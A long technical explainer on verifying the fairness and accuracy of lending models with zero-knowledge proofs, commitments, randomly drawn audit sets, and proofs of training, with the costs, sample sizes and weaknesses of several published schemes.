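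The provider converts the model to whole numbers by multiplying each weight by a scale factor and rounding. With a factor of 1,000, 0.7312 becomes 731. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the factor twice, so the model has to divide the result by 1,000. Proof systems have no ordinary division, so the provider supplies the quotient and remainder, and the proof checks them by multiplication. For 17 divided by 5, the provider supplies 3 and 2, and the proof checks that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2.

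The proof must also limit the size of these numbers. In arithmetic modulo 101, 118 counts as 17, so without a limit the provider could claim a quotient of 23 and a remainder of 3 (23 × 5 + 3 = 118). The equation would hold, but the model's output would be wrong. Solberg attaches such limits to every operation in Sable.

A larger scale factor preserves more accuracy but makes proving slower. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step on one image, raising the factor from 4,096 to 32,768 increased the proving time from 47.5 to 328 seconds. The loss of accuracy is often small. Yadav and colleagues reported a loss of about 1% in ExpProof. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 language models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

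Even so, the two versions can disagree about individuals. If the floating-point model gives an applicant 60.01 and the integer model gives her 59.98, a lender that approves her with the first cannot prove the decision with the second. The auditor would also have measured the gap for a model that the lender never used on applicants. The provider must therefore serve the integer model. The two versions differ more on generated text. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at about one position in seven, and one changed token alters everything after it. On rare inputs, an intermediate number in the integer model exceeds its limit and the model produces no valid result. The audit's rules must specify in advance how to count those cases.

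Song's design avoids the conversion by leaving the servers in floating point, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to a maximum rounding error for each kind of operation, and the proof checks a random sample of operations against those limits. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The looser setting may be enough to catch a service that swaps in a cheaper model for whole replies, but it is poorly suited to loan decisions, where changing one answer is enough to cause the harm.

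### How commitments wear out

Some polynomial commitments can support only a limited number of proofs before they expose the weights. Sable's commitment is a Merkle tree built over an expanded copy of the weights. The provider treats a column of weights as a polynomial and lists its values at twice as many points as there are weights in the column. Each proof reveals a few of those values, chosen at random. Anyone who collects as many values as the column has weights can calculate all of its weights, just as two points determine a straight line.

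Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals 612 of the 16.8 million values listed for a full column, which holds about 8.4 million weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the entire model. A large lender might issue that many within weeks. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

Mixing random values in with the weights delays the leak but, as Song shows, does not prevent it, because the weights become recoverable once as many values have been revealed as there are weights and random values combined. A provider can stay safe by retiring the commitment before that point. FlashProve, the prototype in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a provider commit to a language model and prove that each reply came from it without revealing the weights. Solberg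 puts the limit of a FlashProve commitment at 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar figure of roughly 16 million. A service with a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days. Computing one took 39 minutes for a model with 400 billion weights.

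Each renewal gives a dishonest provider a chance to swap in a different model, which is a bigger problem than the computing time. An auditor who has never seen the weights cannot tell whether the new commitment is to the old model, so the provider must either prove that both commitments are to the same weights or go through the audit again.

Song avoids renewals by checking the revealed values inside the zero-knowledge proof, so no outsider sees them. This requires a long setup proof, which took an hour on one graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and up to 64 bytes of storage per weight. Commitments that the provider can re-randomise for each proof, such as blinded forms of KZG, also avoid the limit.

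### Signing, dating and finding the commitment

A lender could give the auditor a commitment to model A and its applicants a commitment to model B. Every proof would be valid, and no applicant would notice. The following procedure for publishing the commitment prevents this.

1. The lender freezes the whole system, computes the commitment and proves that it is well formed. In Sable, for instance, soundness depends on every weight lying between −127 and 127, which takes a one-time proof if the weights are secret.
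2. It enters the commitment in a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. It does this before the auditor draws any audit data.
3. If the model passes, the auditor signs a record that contains the commitment, the hash of the public parts, the property and threshold tested, and the date.
4. A registry outside the lender's control publishes the record. Applicants take the commitment from the registry and check their proofs against it.

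A FlashProve commitment is a 6.5 MB download, so the auditor in such a system would sign its hash. The log matters for disputes as well as for the order of the audit, since an applicant refused in March may not complain until September. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes similar logs for services that run on trusted hardware. These logs keep the software's fingerprints over time, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day.

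### Updates and parallel versions

Retraining or fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model needs a new commitment and a new audit, however small the change. ZkAudit can prove that the new weights came from running a stated training procedure on committed data, starting from a public model. Its cheapest proofs cost $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. This proof establishes the new model's origin, but the auditor still has to measure the new model's gap.

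Smaller changes need less computation but may need as much scrutiny. Song keeps the hidden prompts and the sampling key in a separate part of the commitment, so a provider that rewrites a prompt can reuse the part that holds the weights. The current version still has to repeat the setup proof. A new prompt can change as many decisions as new weights would, so the auditor should treat it as a new model until tests show otherwise. The registry also needs an end date for each version, or a lender could go back to a model that passed an older, laxer audit and prove its decisions against the old record.

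Many companies run two versions of a model at once to compare them. Suppose model C approves 70% of men and 70% of women, and model D approves 40% of each. Both have a gap of zero and would pass an audit. If the lender sends men to C and women to D, the gap is 0.30, yet every applicant receives a valid proof against a properly signed commitment. The commitment should therefore also include the rule that assigns applicants to versions, and the auditor has to measure the gap across both versions together.

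## Step two: drawing the audit data after the model is fixed

After the lender publishes its commitment, someone has to choose the audit set S, the applicants on whom the auditor will measure the gap. The commitment must come first because a lender that knows S in advance can forge its data to suit S.

The fairness proof covers only the 2,000 people in S. Extending its result to everyone who may apply takes statistical inference, which requires the model to be independent of the sample. If the lender fixes its model before the auditor draws S at random, S can be unrepresentative only by chance, and the auditor can calculate how likely that is. If the lender sees S first, it can search for a model that behaves well on exactly those people, and the result on S is then little evidence of how the model treats other applicants.

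Adding a proof of training would not expose the forgery, because the provider follows the training procedure correctly, using data it selected to produce the forgery.

### How far a forged audit can mislead

Luck and colleagues measured the damage on six standard datasets about income, employment, credit and crime. From each, they set aside 30% of the records to represent the public and showed the provider an audit set of 1,000 records (500 for the smallest dataset) in advance. After seeing the audit set, the provider chose its training data and trained a decision tree on that data.

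The most extreme of these trees produced the scores of over 99% and under 30% mentioned earlier. For fairness, the researchers compared men and women on three of the datasets. The demographic parity gap was close to 0 in the audit but close to 1 in use, so in use the model approved nearly everyone of one sex and refused nearly everyone of the other. The researchers also simulated an insurer that saves money by denying claims. Its denial rate looked ordinary on the audit set, but it denied almost all claims outside that set. The attacks on accuracy and fairness worked even when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set.

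An auditor could try to detect forgery by comparing the provider's training data with the audit set, and cryptographers have built zero-knowledge proofs for such comparisons. Luck and colleagues tried two common tests, Welch's t-test for differences in averages and Levene's test for differences in spread. In their tabulated runs on employment data, neither test detected any of the forged datasets at the usual 5% significance level. The forged data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. An auditor could treat an unusually close match as suspicious, but the provider can loosen the match if it accepts a higher risk of failing the audit. Some other test may do better, though Luck and colleagues think it unlikely.

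The evidence is strongest for decision trees, where there is also a proof that the attack works if the tree keeps growing until it fits all its training data. A shallow tree has too few branches to give a thousand people special treatment. Results for neural networks are preliminary and weaker. On employment data, a network averaged 89% accuracy in the audit and 70% outside it. A real lender would also have little use for a gap of 1, since its applicants would soon notice that it lends only to men. But a lender that wants to hide model B's gap of 0.15 needs far less distortion, which its applicants would find much harder to notice.

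### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues then looked for the weakness in nine published schemes. Four prove a model's accuracy: Zhang and colleagues' protocol for decision trees, zkCNN for image classifiers, ezDPS for support vector machines (an older type of classifier), and Kang and colleagues' protocol for neural networks. Another four concern fairness: *Confidential-PROFITT*, FairProof, OATH, and the method in *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025). The ninth, Confidential-DPproof, concerns differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much effect on the trained model.

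| Scheme | Resists data forging? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Depends on use | Suggests public test data, which the provider can know in advance |
| zkCNN | Depends on use | Same |
| ezDPS | Depends on use | Same |
| *Confidential-PROFITT* | No | Provider chooses the data |
| Confidential-DPproof | No | Provider chooses the training data |
| *P2NIA* | No | Provider supplies the test data and the model's answers |
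| Kang and colleagues | Yes | Provider commits before it sees the test data |
| FairProof | Yes | Each client gets a separate certificate, so there is no audit set |
| OATH | Yes | Also checks the queries of real clients |

Six of the nine are therefore at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography in them is sound, as Luck and colleagues stress, and the proofs establish what they state. But most of the papers either don't specify when the provider learns the audit data or rely on the provider to use honest data. The first three schemes in the table need only a rule that the provider must commit before anyone draws the test data, which requires no new mathematics.

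The schemes that resist forging also have limits. FairProof gives no assurance before the model is deployed. OATH lets either side supply the data for its initial certificate, and if the provider supplies it, the certificate is as weak as P2NIA's until the checks on real queries begin. All three prove results only for the people tested and don't calculate how far those results extend to others.

The idea of keeping test data from the provider predates most of these schemes. Segal, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, already treated test data known only to the tester and test data known to the provider as separate cases. The data-forging attack was first described in 2025, in *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, and the full paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

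### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy that Luck and colleagues propose is a protocol they call commit-sample-prove. Applied to the lender, it runs as follows.

1. The lender commits to its model and sends com to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n people independently and at random from the population that the certificate is meant to cover, and sends this audit set S to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the model inside com passes a stated test on S.
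4. The auditor accepts or rejects the proof.

They prove a theorem about what acceptance means. A finite sample can't separate a model that just meets a standard from one that just misses it, so the theorem uses two standards, a target and a looser fallback. The test on S has to satisfy two conditions for every possible model:

- if the model meets the target, it fails the test with probability at most p₁;
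- if the model misses even the fallback, it passes the test with probability at most p₂.

The theorem also requires the commitment to be binding and hiding, and the proof system to be complete, knowledge sound and zero knowledge. Under these conditions, an honest lender whose model meets the target fails the audit with probability at most p₁. A dishonest lender whose model misses the fallback passes with probability at most p₂ plus the tiny chance of cheating the proof system.

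The second condition applies to a model fixed before the auditor draws S, but a commitment doesn't logically determine a single model. Many files can have the same hash, and the commitment is binding only because nobody can find two of them. To establish the second claim, the proof of the theorem therefore runs the same lender again with the same commitment and a fresh audit set. Knowledge soundness makes it possible to extract a model from each successful run. If the two models are the same, that model has passed on a sample drawn independently of it, which is unlikely for a bad model. If they differ, the lender has found two models for one commitment, which binding rules out.

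The theorem covers a single attempt. If p₂ is 0.0007 and the lender may submit 100 bad models, each with a fresh audit set, its chance of getting at least one through can be as high as 7%. The audit's rules should limit the number of attempts and record every failure. They should also count withdrawing after seeing the audit set as a failure, because otherwise the lender could keep withdrawing until it got a favorable sample. Kang and colleagues' scheme discourages withdrawal by having both parties pay a deposit. The provider commits to its model and the client to its test set. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot or will not prove the promised accuracy.

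### How many people the auditor needs

For accuracy, the test compares the model's error rate on S with a pass mark. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often that rate strays from the true error rate in the population. For n independently drawn people and any margin d,

P( | error rate on S − true error rate | ≥ d ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²).

With n = 10,000 and d = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2 exp(−8) is about 0.0007. With n = 40,000 and d = 0.01, the exponent is again −8, so both choices keep p₁ and p₂ under 0.001. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and the proof usually requires more computation as their number grows.

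The certificate is looser than the target by 2d. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 5%, and d is 0.02. If the pass mark were also 5%, an honest provider whose model has a true error rate of exactly 5% would fail about half the time, so the auditor raises the pass mark by d, to 7%. But a model with a true error rate just under 9% may also score 7% on a lucky sample. A pass therefore only supports the claim that the true error rate is at most 9%, the target plus 2d. A model with a true error rate between 5% and 9% may pass or fail, depending on the sample.

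The auditor can decide who bears this uncertainty through its choice of pass mark. To certify that the true error rate is at most 5%, it can require a measured rate of at most 3%. Honest providers can then count on passing only if their model's true error rate is 1% or less.

The calculation assumes that the auditor fixes n in advance. If the auditor keeps adding people until the lender passes, the lender gets many chances to pass, and the bound no longer holds.

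### The larger margin for demographic parity

The demographic parity gap depends on two approval rates, and the sample can be wrong about both. If each rate strays by less than d, the gap strays by less than 2d. In Luck and colleagues' version for demographic parity, the lender passes if the gap on S is at most θ + 2d, and the certificate shows that the true gap is at most θ + 4d. Both error probabilities are at most

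4 exp(−2 n_min d²),

where n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. If a sample of 100,000 people includes 10,000 women, n_min is 10,000, and the auditor would get the same guarantee with 80,000 fewer men. The gap compares rates within each group, so the auditor can draw the two groups separately, in equal numbers, without distorting the result.

These are the sample sizes that keep both error probabilities at or below 0.001 when θ = 0.05:

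| People drawn from each group | d | Passes if the gap on S is at most | Certificate: true gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 10,400 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 41,500 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women is far too small for this purpose. Model B, with its true gap of 0.15, would pass about nine times in ten. With 10,400 people from each group, it would almost certainly fail.

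A regulator that wants the certificate to set the limit at 0.05 needs an even larger sample. Model A has a true gap of 0.02. To be nearly sure that Model A passes and that any model with a gap above 0.05 fails, the auditor needs a margin of 0.0075 and about 73,700 people from each group.

These numbers are conservative because the bound treats the two rates separately and allows each its full error. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the rates reduces the sample needed for the guarantee in the table's second row to about 4,750 people from each group. This sharper calculation is the better choice when audit data is hard to find.

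### Tossing coins for the test data

In commit-sample-prove, the auditor draws the sample, and the theorem assumes it does so honestly. A lender may fear that a hostile auditor will pick unusual applicants to make the lender fail, while the public may fear that a friendly one will pick easy applicants or give the lender the list before it commits. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) removes the auditor's control over the sample by combining commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with joint coin tossing. Three of its five authors also worked on the data-forging paper.

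Coin tossing lets two parties who distrust each other produce a random number that neither controls. They can use that number to pick one of 1,000 numbered test cases after the lender has committed to its model.

1. The auditor picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 417, and sends the lender a commitment to it.
2. The lender picks its own number, say 802, and announces it.
3. The auditor opens its commitment, and the lender checks it.
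4. They add the numbers and keep the last three digits. The sum is 1,219, so they use test case 219.

The lender chose 802 without knowing the auditor's number, and the auditor could not change 417 after hearing the lender's. If either of them picked at random, the result is random. For a whole audit set, the two sides can use the same kind of exchange to generate one long random string, called a seed, and feed it to an agreed program that draws all the test cases. Anyone with the record of the exchange can rerun the program and confirm that it draws the same cases.

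The party that opens last learns the result first and can refuse to continue if it dislikes it, so the rules have to penalise refusal. Coin tossing also doesn't protect against collusion between the lender and the auditor, who can agree on both numbers beforehand. An outside source of randomness that neither can predict, such as a public lottery draw held after the commitment, would prevent this.

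Masserova and colleagues tested their protocol on decision trees, neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the results of many small trees. For an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 3 and an audit set of 10,000 samples with 10 features each, the provider took 42 seconds to make the proof and the auditor took 2 seconds to check it. The whole audit takes place before the model is deployed and needs no data from real users.

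Luck and colleagues' formula gives a margin d of about 0.029 for 10,000 people split equally between two groups. With a threshold of 0.05, the certificate could only show that the true gap is below about 0.17. The third row of the table requires 83,000 people in total. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of people, that proof would take about six minutes, which is manageable for a lender that audits its model a few times a year. For models of this size, finding suitable test cases is likely to be harder than producing the proof.

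### Who can supply the data

The theorem assumes that the auditor can draw people at random from the population that matters. For the lender, this population is its future applicants, and nobody has a list of them.

An audit of demographic parity needs realistic applications and each applicant's group, but no record of what the right decision would have been. An audit of accuracy also needs that record. In lending, the right decision is known only years later, when borrowers have repaid or defaulted, and it is never known for people whom every lender refused.

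The lender usually has the best records of past applicants, but it also has a reason to distort them. Lafargue and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor sees only the data the company discloses, while a supervisory authority has access to all of it and can check whether the disclosed data is representative. If such an authority exists, it would do better to draw the sample itself, after the lender has committed to its model. A lender could also commit to its full set of records before a joint coin toss selects the rows. That would stop it from picking favourable rows, but not from inventing or deleting records before it commits.

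In *P2NIA*, the provider generates artificial records from part of its training data and gives them to the auditor with the model's decisions on them, so no real person's record leaves the company. This suits an auditor who knows nothing about the provider's clients. But Luck and colleagues point out that the provider can report false decisions, because the method doesn't prove that the reported decisions came from the model. Adding a proof of inference would fix that but wouldn't prevent data forging, since the provider would still know the audit set before committing to a model.

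Artificial data is safer if somebody else generates it. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating audit data from real records, with enough added noise to protect the people in them. A coin toss can supply the generator's random numbers, so it can produce fresh cases without limit. The paper acknowledges that this data is poorly suited to some fairness measures, such as conditional use accuracy equality, which requires approvals to be correct equally often in both groups, and likewise refusals. The theorem also covers only the population sampled, which here is the generator's output. If artificial applications differ recognisably from real ones, a dishonest provider's model can treat the two differently, and drawing more artificial applications will not expose it.

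Real populations also change. A certificate based on last year's applicants may not hold after a recession or a new advertising campaign. This is one reason *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of the OATH paper, argues for checking decisions as the provider makes them.

### Why an audit set works only once

In step 2 of commit-sample-prove, the lender receives the whole audit set. It can keep a copy, so the set is useless for testing the lender's next model or any other company that might obtain the copy. Evaluators of language models face the same problem. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how an outside evaluator who sends questions to a company's system risks disclosing "the test" to the "tested".

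Saving half of the questions for the next audit works if the auditor splits them at random and the lender never sees the saved half. Mixing old questions with new ones is much riskier, because the attacks succeeded even when the attacker knew only part of the audit set.

Each audit needs fresh data, so for a lender that retrains its model every month, a sample of 10,400 people from each group comes to about 250,000 people a year, and a sample of 41,500 comes to about a million. Few lenders have that many new applicants, and an auditor would struggle to find them elsewhere. The simplest ways to reduce the number are to update the model less often or allow a wider margin.

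Luck and colleagues mention two other options. Secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data, could keep the audit set hidden from the lender during the audit. Even then, the lender learns a little about the set from every pass or fail, so the same set should not be reused indefinitely. Alternatively, the auditor can test the model continuously on real users' queries, which provide fresh data without separate collection, but the first users receive decisions before anyone has evidence that the model is fair.

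### Proofs of private training

Commit-sample-prove works for accuracy and fairness because an auditor can measure both on people whom the provider did not choose. Differential privacy, however, is a property of how the provider trained the model, so the relevant data is the training data and the auditor has no later sample to draw. A hospital that trains a model on patient records might use Confidential-DPproof to show that it followed the standard private training procedure, which adds a measured amount of noise at each step.

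Patients can be poorly protected even when the proof is valid. The amount of noise depends on assumptions about the data, in particular that each person contributed only one record. If the provider's dataset breaks that assumption, the procedure still runs as promised but protects some people much less than certified. Hiding the audit set from the provider doesn't prevent this, because the provider can do it without knowing the audit set.

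An auditor could instead attack the finished model to see how much it leaks about its training data, for example by trying to guess whether a given person's record was included. Such tests often take a lot of computation, and they too depend on assumptions about the training data that the auditor cannot check.

Luck and colleagues suggest that each person whose data the provider uses should sign their own record with a personal cryptographic key. The provider would then prove that every record in the committed training data carries a valid signature from a different person, which would prevent it from counting one person several times. Each person would need a key, and a trusted body would have to confirm that each key belongs to a real and separate person. It is still an open question how to make such proofs efficient and whether they would stop other kinds of forging.

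## Step three: proving that the committed model is fair

Once the lender has published com and the auditor has drawn S, the lender has to prove that its model is fair. It can choose among four statements:

- the model's approval rates for men and women on S differ by at most θ;
- the lender trained the model by a procedure designed to produce fair models;
- the weights keep the gap below some limit on any data with certain averages and ranges;
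- the model would have made the same decision about a particular applicant if she had been a man.

Each statement needs its own kind of proof, and a model that satisfies one of them may fail another.

### Counting decisions inside the proof

The most direct method is to prove the model's decision on every person in S and count the approvals. South and colleagues (2024) used a more general version, combining proofs of a model's outputs on a public dataset into an attestation of its accuracy or bias. Franzese and colleagues use the method in the first phase of OATH, before the model serves any clients.

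1. The lender commits to the model and the audit data.
2. For each person, it commits to the decision o, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and proves that the committed model made it.
3. The proof derives two bits from the person's record. The bit a is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and b is the reverse. It adds a and b to the numbers of men and women, N_a and N_b, and adds a × o and b × o to the numbers of approved men and approved women, c_a and c_b.
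4. The lender proves that | c_a / N_a − c_b / N_b | ≤ θ.

With five applicants, the counters develop like this:

| Applicant | a | b | o | N_a | c_a | N_b | c_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, approved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, refused | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, refused | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman, approved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Man, approved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

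The lender approved 2/3 of the men and 1/2 of the women, a gap of 1/6. A proof in whole numbers can avoid division by multiplying both sides of the condition by N_a × N_b, which is 6, and by the denominator of θ. If θ is 1/5, the condition becomes 5 × | 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 | ≤ 6, or 5 ≤ 6, which is true. If θ is 1/20, it becomes 20 ≤ 6, which is false, so the lender can't produce a valid proof. The counters stay inside commitments, and the proof goes through the same steps for every applicant, so the auditor learns only that the final condition holds.

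The θ in this proof is the pass mark, including the margin for sampling error, so it would be 0.09 in the earlier example with 10,400 people from each group.

OATH also lets the lender repair an unfair model before the proof by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. The lender searches for suitable cut-offs on its own computers and commits to them. The proof then only has to check the resulting decisions, which takes much less computation than proving the search. American law generally forbids lenders to take an applicant's sex into account, so a lender there would have to use the same cut-off for everyone, and the proof's counting works for that case too.

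For a logistic regression model, which scores each applicant by a weighted sum of the inputs, this phase took 156 seconds on a laptop for the 45,222 records of Adult, a standard income dataset. It took under ten seconds for a dataset of 1,993 records. Later proof systems are much faster. In *FAIRZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) implemented the same method as a baseline. On one core of a laptop, they proved all the Adult decisions in 5.4 seconds for logistic regression and 40 seconds for a small neural network. The auditor needed at most 1.4 seconds to check these proofs, although the larger one was a 614 MB download. At the same speed, proving the neural network's decisions for an audit set of 20,800 people would take less than 20 seconds.

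Large models take longer to audit, because the auditor needs just as many people but each prediction takes longer to prove. Franzese and colleagues estimated about nine minutes per prediction for ResNet-101, an image classifier, with a fast proof system of the time. At that rate, an audit set of 20,800 people would take 130 days. The counting adds little time, so any speedup in proofs of inference shortens the whole audit.

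*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real lending audit, using American mortgage applications from 2022. Its first design added up all the decisions in one proof, but the numbers became too large for the proof system after a few thousand rows. The second added the decisions in pairs, which was exact but took too long to compile. The final design split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and proved each batch in under four seconds. The fairness gap from the combined batches was within 0.0029 of the gap on all the held-out test data.

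This demonstration lacked some of the protections a real audit needs. The random sample came from a fixed, published string, so a dishonest bank could have worked out the sample before training its model. The prototype also had no separate commitment to the weights, and its software could not handle gradient-boosted trees.

Uddin and colleagues also ran into a data problem unrelated to cryptography. Their calculation treated a special code in the mortgage data as an ordinary number, which disrupted the proofs and distorted the fairness gap. They solved this by committing to a published set of cleaning rules. An auditor should ask for such rules before the lender commits to anything, since a proof would have certified even the distorted gap.

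Language models often don't make yes-or-no decisions that an auditor could count, so *zkLLMPoT* measures the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts the next word badly. It measures fairness as the difference in loss between two sets of texts, such as texts by men and texts by women. The auditor picks the texts after the provider has committed to the model. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A model that predicts both sets of texts equally well may still give worse advice to women, so if a lender uses a language model to decide applications, the auditor should count those decisions.

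The main weakness of counting is that the proof covers only the people in S, so the auditor must draw S after the commitment, as in AudiFair.

### Proving how the lender trained the model

A proof of training shows where the committed weights came from. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost models. Under its definition, anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated training algorithm produces the committed model. The proof reveals neither the dataset nor the model. If the algorithm tends to produce fair models, the proof is also evidence of fairness.

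*Confidential-PROFITT*, published in 2023, applies this idea to decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and to random forests, which combine many trees. Its training algorithm limits how strongly any question may separate the two groups, and the lender proves that every question in the committed tree respects the limit. For example, if 100 men and 100 women reach the same point in the tree, the algorithm would avoid a question to which 90 of the men and 20 of the women answer yes, because the answer would be a good way to guess an applicant's sex. A question to which 55 of the men and 50 of the women answer yes would be acceptable.

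The proof is fairly fast. Franzese and colleagues report half a millisecond per client query, or about eight minutes in total if they averaged over a million queries, as they appear to do for OATH. But it works only for models trained with this algorithm. Luck and colleagues point out that it is also vulnerable to data forging, because the provider supplies the training data. Questions that hardly separate men from women in the forged data may separate them sharply among real applicants.

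Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights. ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, proves that each correction was computed correctly and then lets the auditor ask questions about the resulting model.

1. The provider commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which training uses the examples, so the provider cannot choose an order that steers the result.
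3. For each batch of examples, the provider proves that it ran the model, calculated how to change the weights to reduce the errors, and changed them accordingly.
4. It publishes these proofs with a commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends an audit function F, which can be any calculation on the data and the weights. The provider returns the result with a proof.

The third step is sensitive to rounding, because the corrections are often so small that whole-number division would round them down to zero. ZkAudit therefore rounds to the nearest whole number. To show that 18 / 5 rounds to 4, the proof checks that 2 × 18 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 4 + 1 and that the remainder, 1, is less than 10. Three image classifiers scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher with this method than with rounding down.

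Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that proving a full training run for an image classifier cost at least $282 if the model was to stay within one percentage point of its floating-point accuracy. Auditing a finished model is often much cheaper. For a small film recommender, checking how highly it ranked a film that a user suspected was being suppressed cost $0.42 for a result accurate to within five percentage points and $10.59 for one accurate to within one point. Auditing how the recommendations would change if the inputs changed cost $8,456 because it required proving the training twice.

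Their audit for demographic disparity cost $108. It identifies the group each training item belongs to and computes summary statistics, so it describes the training data and not the model's decisions. They ran it on 1,020 photographs of flowers, so the experiment measured the cost but didn't test whether the audit would find discrimination against people.

An audit function can also calculate the demographic parity gap on S, but then the auditor is back to counting decisions. That doesn't require the proof of training, because the committed weights have the same gap on S however the lender obtained them.

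Training proofs are still slow to produce for larger networks. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Garg and colleagues first formulated the idea, and Kaizen then made it more practical for deep networks by improving how the proofs of many training steps combine. Garg and colleagues' 2023 experiments were on logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes for each step on VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

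Newer proposals are designed to prove less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural starting point, because the provider can leave a large model unchanged and train only a small added part. The provider can also combine the proofs for all the steps into a single certificate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists the kinds of cheating that such a proof rules out: using a forbidden training example, skipping or reordering updates, changing the training settings and exceeding data quotas. *zkLLMPoT* (the "PoT" stands for "proof of training") proves only how well the finished model does on the auditor's texts, and does not cover the training steps.

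A proof of training is therefore most useful for questions about training itself, such as whether a provider added the noise that differential privacy requires or left out data it had no right to use.

### Bounding the gap from the weights

Zhang and colleagues' own system, FairZK, needs no audit set. It uses two public figures for each input, such as income or years in employment:

- δ, the difference between the average for men and the average for women;
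- Δ, the largest distance between any person's value and the average for that person's group.

A census office might publish these figures. Alternatively, another data owner could calculate them from private records and prove the calculation correct, which took 13.6 seconds for the Adult dataset. The lender then proves that the committed weights and the public figures give a certain score. A theorem shows that the gap can't exceed this score on any data that fits the figures.

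For logistic regression, the score is

¼ × | w · δ | + ½ × ( |w| · Δ ),

where w is the list of weights and the dots mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The first term measures how far apart the weights push two average people, one from each group. The second allows for everyone who isn't average. The factor ¼ comes from the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, whose steepest slope is ¼.

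Suppose the lender's model has a single input, income on a suitable scale, with a weight of 2. The average man is 0.3 above the average woman, and nobody is more than 1 away from the average for their group. The score is ¼ × 0.6 + ½ × 2 = 1.15. Since no gap can exceed 1, this score rules nothing out. The second term contributes 1 of the 1.15, and is calculated as if everyone in one group were as far as possible above the average and everyone in the other as far as possible below.

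Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, and the bound has to track the difference between the groups through every layer. To do this, FairZK uses each matrix's spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can increase the length of any list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). For example, a matrix that triples the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 3. If the two groups differ only in the second input, the layer doesn't increase the difference, but the bound must still allow for a threefold increase. With three such layers, it must allow for a 27-fold increase. The bound also includes an allowance at each layer for people who aren't average.

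Calculating a spectral norm inside a proof is slow, so the lender calculates it outside and proves that the answer is right. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives a new matrix that stretches vectors in certain directions without turning them. The largest stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is the square of the spectral norm. In the example the factors are 9 and 1, so the spectral norm is 3. The lender supplies all the directions and factors, and the proof checks each of them by multiplication, with a small allowance for rounding.

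A dishonest lender could leave out the 9, list the 1 twice and claim a norm of 1. The proof prevents this by also checking that all the directions are at right angles to one another, so the same direction can't be listed twice. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this method took about a thousandth of the time estimated for calculating the norm inside a general-purpose proof.

FairZK is fast as a result. On one core of a laptop, it took 3.5 seconds to generate a proof for a network with 808,000 parameters and 343 seconds for one with 47 million. The auditor needed 16 seconds to check the larger proof, which was 1.2 GB.

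The bounds, however, are too loose to limit the gap. Every score that Zhang and colleagues report for their test models is above 1, as they acknowledge:

| Data and model | Actual gap | FairZK's score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression trained for fairness | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| Adult, ordinary network | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| Adult, network with partial fairness training | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Adult, network with full fairness training | 0.007 | 54.79 |
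| German credit data, ordinary network | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |

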